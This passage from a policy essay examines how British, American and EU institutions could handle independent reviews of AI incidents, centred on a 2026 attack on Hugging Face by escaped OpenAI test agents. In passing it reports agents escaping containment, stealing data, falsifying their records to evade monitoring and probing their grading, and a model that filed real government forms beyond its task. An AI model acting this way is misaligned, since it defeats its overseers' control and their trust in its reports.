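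The government also has no power to halt a dangerous system. A minister who believed that the panel was wrong and the model unsafe could do little except say so, and might say so more forcefully as a result. If ministers could order a developer to stop, rejecting a report would be much more serious, because a minister might stop a model that the panel had found safe, or let one run against the panel's advice. The developer could challenge an order to stop in court, and patients might be able to challenge a refusal to issue one.

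The committee also found too little protection for whistleblowers, so an employee who knew that the developer had never made the call might not come forward. It found no agreed definition of acceptable harms and risks either, so the panel and the minister might agree on every fact about the escape and still disagree about whether it was serious enough to report.

The committee thinks decisions about what risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Wilson's ministers made much the same argument about national security in 1967. It is a good reason to let a minister impose stricter rules than an inquiry recommends, but accountability to Parliament does not give a minister special knowledge of facts, such as what an AISI official said on the telephone.

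## What would follow in the United States and the European Union

In 1959 and 1967 the reviewers finished their reports, ministers published them, and the government then had to explain why it disagreed. An American administration can avoid explaining itself by removing the reviewers before they report or by withholding their findings. But the president does not control state prosecutors or the courts, and they can investigate an AI safety incident without federal help. In the European Union, the institution that receives expert warnings about AI models also decides whether to penalise the developer.

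### The dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to examine major computer break-ins, much as the National Transportation Safety Board examines air crashes. Its members were federal officials and private experts, so it was only partly independent of the government, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Still, in 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials, and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

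Later that year the board began to examine Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials linked to the Chinese government. The group had broken into several large telephone companies and in some cases reached the systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board's. The board had not yet published any findings on Salt Typhoon.

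Huffman wrote in his memo that the department wanted to stop misusing resources and to put national security first. The members could apply to return. A department official told reporters that the department would no longer tolerate committees that worked against its mission or the president's agenda. The order left the Salt Typhoon inquiry without its investigators, but it covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop that inquiry in particular.

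The administration dismissed the board's members before they had finished their inquiry, so it never had to reject a finding. The board's supporters had no finished report to cite, whereas Wilson's critics in 1967 could compare the White Paper with Radcliffe's report.

The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face did not work for the government, so no president could dismiss them. But they depended on OpenAI for access, and a government can pressure a developer, as the White House reportedly did over AISI's testing in September 2026. A government could make a similar request about an outside investigator, and the public might never hear of it.

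### CAISSI and the White House

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A Commerce official said that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

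On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former government officials. The centre had no permanent leader. In April the administration had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

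Some critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and had commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his council of science advisers.

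The coordination argument is reasonable, since CAISSI is part of the administration's plans to test models before release. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding, but if the centre does not publish its results, outsiders cannot find out whether anyone did. If an independent review found that an escaped model was more dangerous than the administration had said, the White House could reply that its own experts, who would report to it, had disagreed, and it could do so without showing their work.

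The science advisers' report may be harder to ignore. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a president who receives a public report from a presidential advisory committee must tell Congress within a year how the administration proposes to act on the recommendations or why it will not act. British ministers have no such duty under the Inquiries Act. But the American duty covers only recommendations, so a president could comply without addressing a finding about what had happened.

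### Federal plans for reporting incidents

The administration has also begun to collect information about incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one on a State Department website. In runs in May and August, the model submitted a total of 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents to the government.

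The next day three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for developers. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction, and so compromises the limits its operator had set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit this definition easily. The agencies also ask companies to report near misses, keep records that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause of an incident, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

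These practices would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI erased the agents' messages while replacing a system and restarted its tests within days. But they are voluntary, and in September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" without saying how the government would check on them. The reports would also go to federal agencies and not necessarily to the public. An administration could then be in the same position as Wilson, who relied on a damage assessment that the Radcliffe committee had not seen. It could answer an independent review by saying, perhaps correctly, that it knew more than the reviewers, and readers would be unable to check.

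The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can issue subpoenas requiring companies to hand over evidence when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. It could investigate a company that promised more safety than it provided.

The FTC could therefore get records that METR and Redwood could only request. It may be a weaker check on the White House, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 and the remaining commissioners might hesitate to publish findings that contradicted the president. Congress may be more willing to do so, and it can also demand documents and testimony. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. From January 2027 they will be able to call CAISSI's staff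 as witnesses and ask what the centre found.

### California's reporting law and its lawsuit

California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The wording of the law probably explains this. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents stole data and falsified small parts of their records, but nobody was hurt.

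Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

A minister or governor who wanted to play down the incident could have quoted the officials' answer, but it settled only whether OpenAI had to file a particular form. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could use other laws. He opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

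The suit relies on California's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it was careful. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the complaint as saying that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped.

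These allegations concern subjects, such as OpenAI's safeguards, that the METR and Redwood investigators had agreed not to examine. A finding that the agents wanted to learn how OpenAI was grading them does not show whether the company was reckless, so both sides in the lawsuit could accept the investigators' main conclusions.

OpenAI has already used the review in its defence. A spokesperson cited the independent report as part of the company's "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened, and said the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI company had found. Bonta's office disputes that openness. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI was more open with three researchers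 it had invited than with the state's attorney general, for the obvious reason that the researchers could not sue.

### What a court can do

Bonta's accusation, like Wilson's, is not a neutral finding. He is an elected politician, and the complaint gives only one side. But he cannot decide whether the accusation is true. If the case goes to trial, he will have to prove it, and OpenAI can challenge his evidence. If he loses, he can appeal or criticize the decision publicly, but he cannot reject the ruling in a White Paper and impose the penalties anyway.

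A court also has better means of finding out what happened than the advisory bodies had. Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can penalise a party that refuses to hand over evidence, and can examine disputed claims of secrecy in private. The METR and Redwood investigators had to negotiate for transcripts and accept cuts. OpenAI's lawyers will no doubt resist some of Bonta's demands, but a judge will settle those disputes.

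Finally, a court can order a company to act. Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices, compensate people who lost money and pay penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The total penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. If the judge counted only 80 losses of control, it would be at most $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Counting every customer the company had misled would produce a much larger figure. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than a penalty of either size.

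The public might still not learn much. OpenAI and California could settle without a trial, and settlements often leave the facts undecided. A judge could dismiss the case on a point of law, or a trial could come years after the models involved had become obsolete. A review like METR and Redwood's is better for getting a quick account of what agents did. METR and Redwood published theirs six weeks after the attack ended.

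The federal government would have few ways to stop such a case. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws on AI, but California's suit relies on laws that apply to any business, so it would be harder to challenge than SB 53. Other states can also act, as Florida did in June 2026 when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over alleged harm to consumers. A president who rejected an independent review could not prevent a state court from reaching the same conclusion as the reviewers.

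It would be much harder to sue the administration for the rejection itself. Federal courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and ignoring important contrary evidence may make it so. But the decision generally has to be final and have legal consequences. If the Commerce Department cleared a model for government use after a review had found it unsafe, someone affected might be able to challenge the clearance, but a court could not overturn a press statement calling the review wrong. The result in Britain would probably be similar, although the British ombudsman's findings have more protection than those of most American advisory bodies.

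### The EU's scientific panel

European Union law provides for independent expert advice on AI. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and puts heavier duties on those that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 68, the Commission set up a scientific panel to advise it and recruited 60 independent experts, who took up their posts in June 2026.

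The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. According to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires the agreement of at least a simple majority of members, which is 31 of the 60.

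An alert has to give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company. According to the text of the article on ai-act-law.eu, it may also include information the experts gathered on their own initiative. The panel could therefore attach an outside review such as METR and Redwood's and adopt its conclusions. The panel would also need to argue that the model still posed a risk, because an account of a past incident is not enough on its own.

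After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the AI Office must tell the Board about any measures it takes. Article 90 does not require the Commission to open an investigation, agree with the panel or publish its reasons for disagreeing. The word "suspect" also allows the Commission to accept that the experts had grounds for suspicion and still conclude that the risk was not real.

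### What the Commission can do to developers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the most important of these powers, which do not depend on an alert from the panel.

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from the developer |
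| 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary through independent experts, who may come from the panel |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the Commission doubted an independent review's account of what some agents had done, it could use these powers to demand the transcripts from the developer and ask its own experts to read them. A British minister with the same doubts could not make the developer hand them over. The Commission could also bring a case against a developer that a voluntary review had cleared, though it would have to support its decision with evidence and defend it in the EU's courts if the developer challenged it.

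The Commission has begun to use the first of these powers. OpenAI had notified EU authorities of the attack, and Anthropic's model had reached three outside organisations during tests. Both companies supplied some documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

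The scientific panel played a modest part by contributing questions to the requests after a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed. Uuk notes that the Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions cover the wider pattern of incidents, which METR and Redwood had to leave out.

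*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. In early December, a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Neither company has received a fine or an order to withdraw a model over the incidents.

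The case may depend on whether the Act covers the two incidents, which a technical review cannot settle. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could accept the whole METR and Redwood report and still have no power to punish anyone.

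### Whether the Commission could ignore its experts

An EU court has considered what happens when an institution overrules scientific advice. In 1998 the EU's member governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster, because they feared it would make human infections harder to treat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the evidence came from. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban.

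The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that the institutions did not have to follow the committee, because elected and accountable bodies decide what level of risk society should accept. But an institution that disregards such an opinion must give specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. This rule resembles the one for British ministers who reject the ombudsman's findings, though it may be stricter on scientific questions. The Commission could not reject an opinion merely by saying that it had always understood the risk differently.

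The rule would probably apply if the Commission took a formal decision against the panel's advice, for example by withdrawing a model the experts had called safe. It would be less useful if the panel issued an alert and the Commission did nothing, because there would be no ban or fine for a company to challenge, and a worried citizen would struggle to get a case before the court. Developers can therefore make the Commission justify acting on a risk more easily than the public can make it justify inaction.

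If a review criticised the AI Office, say for failing to act after a developer had told it about an escape, the Commission would be in a more awkward position because it would be judging its own department. The British hypothetical is similar when the inquiry faults AISI. A citizen or resident could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. If the Ombudsman finds any, the institution has three months to reply. The Ombudsman cannot overrule the Commission, but the Commission would at least have to put its reasons in writing.

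### A duty to investigate

The rules in California and the EU cover what developers must report to the authorities. In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed that the law also require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the Hugging Face case as its main example. California had not required a report, and the EU had received one but had no rule requiring an outside investigation. The voluntary review by METR and Redwood had left important questions unanswered.

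GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to specify what data developers must keep. Companies would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them. Together these changes would remove several weaknesses of the 2026 review. OpenAI would not have been able to choose whether to let investigators in, and the investigators would have had a legal basis for asking about messages the company had erased.

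The duties would fall almost entirely on developers. A government that disagreed with the investigators could still say so, as Wilson did, and none of GovAI's seven recommendations would require it to give reasons. But the proposal would make rejection more difficult. Ministers could no longer prevent an embarrassing inquiry by declining to set one up. If investigators had the full records, ministers would also find it harder to reject their report on the grounds that the company had chosen the evidence. Much would depend on who appointed the investigators, because a government department could dismiss its own appointees in the middle of an inquiry, as Huffman dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

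Another recommendation could weaken the courts as a check on a government that ignored investigators. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported incidents early and candidly. The case is strong because, as Hoefer points out, a frank report of what engineers knew and when would be just as useful to a prosecutor as to a safety researcher. But if the protection kept such reports out of court, investigators would learn more while a state attorney general would find it harder to prove a case like California's.

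American transport law deals with both problems. People suing over an air crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports, so the facts remain available to a court. When the board makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would need to cover findings as well as recommendations to apply to a government in Wilson's position. Even then, it would only require the government to respond. The board's independence also has limits. In 2025 Trump removed one of its members, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term had ended.
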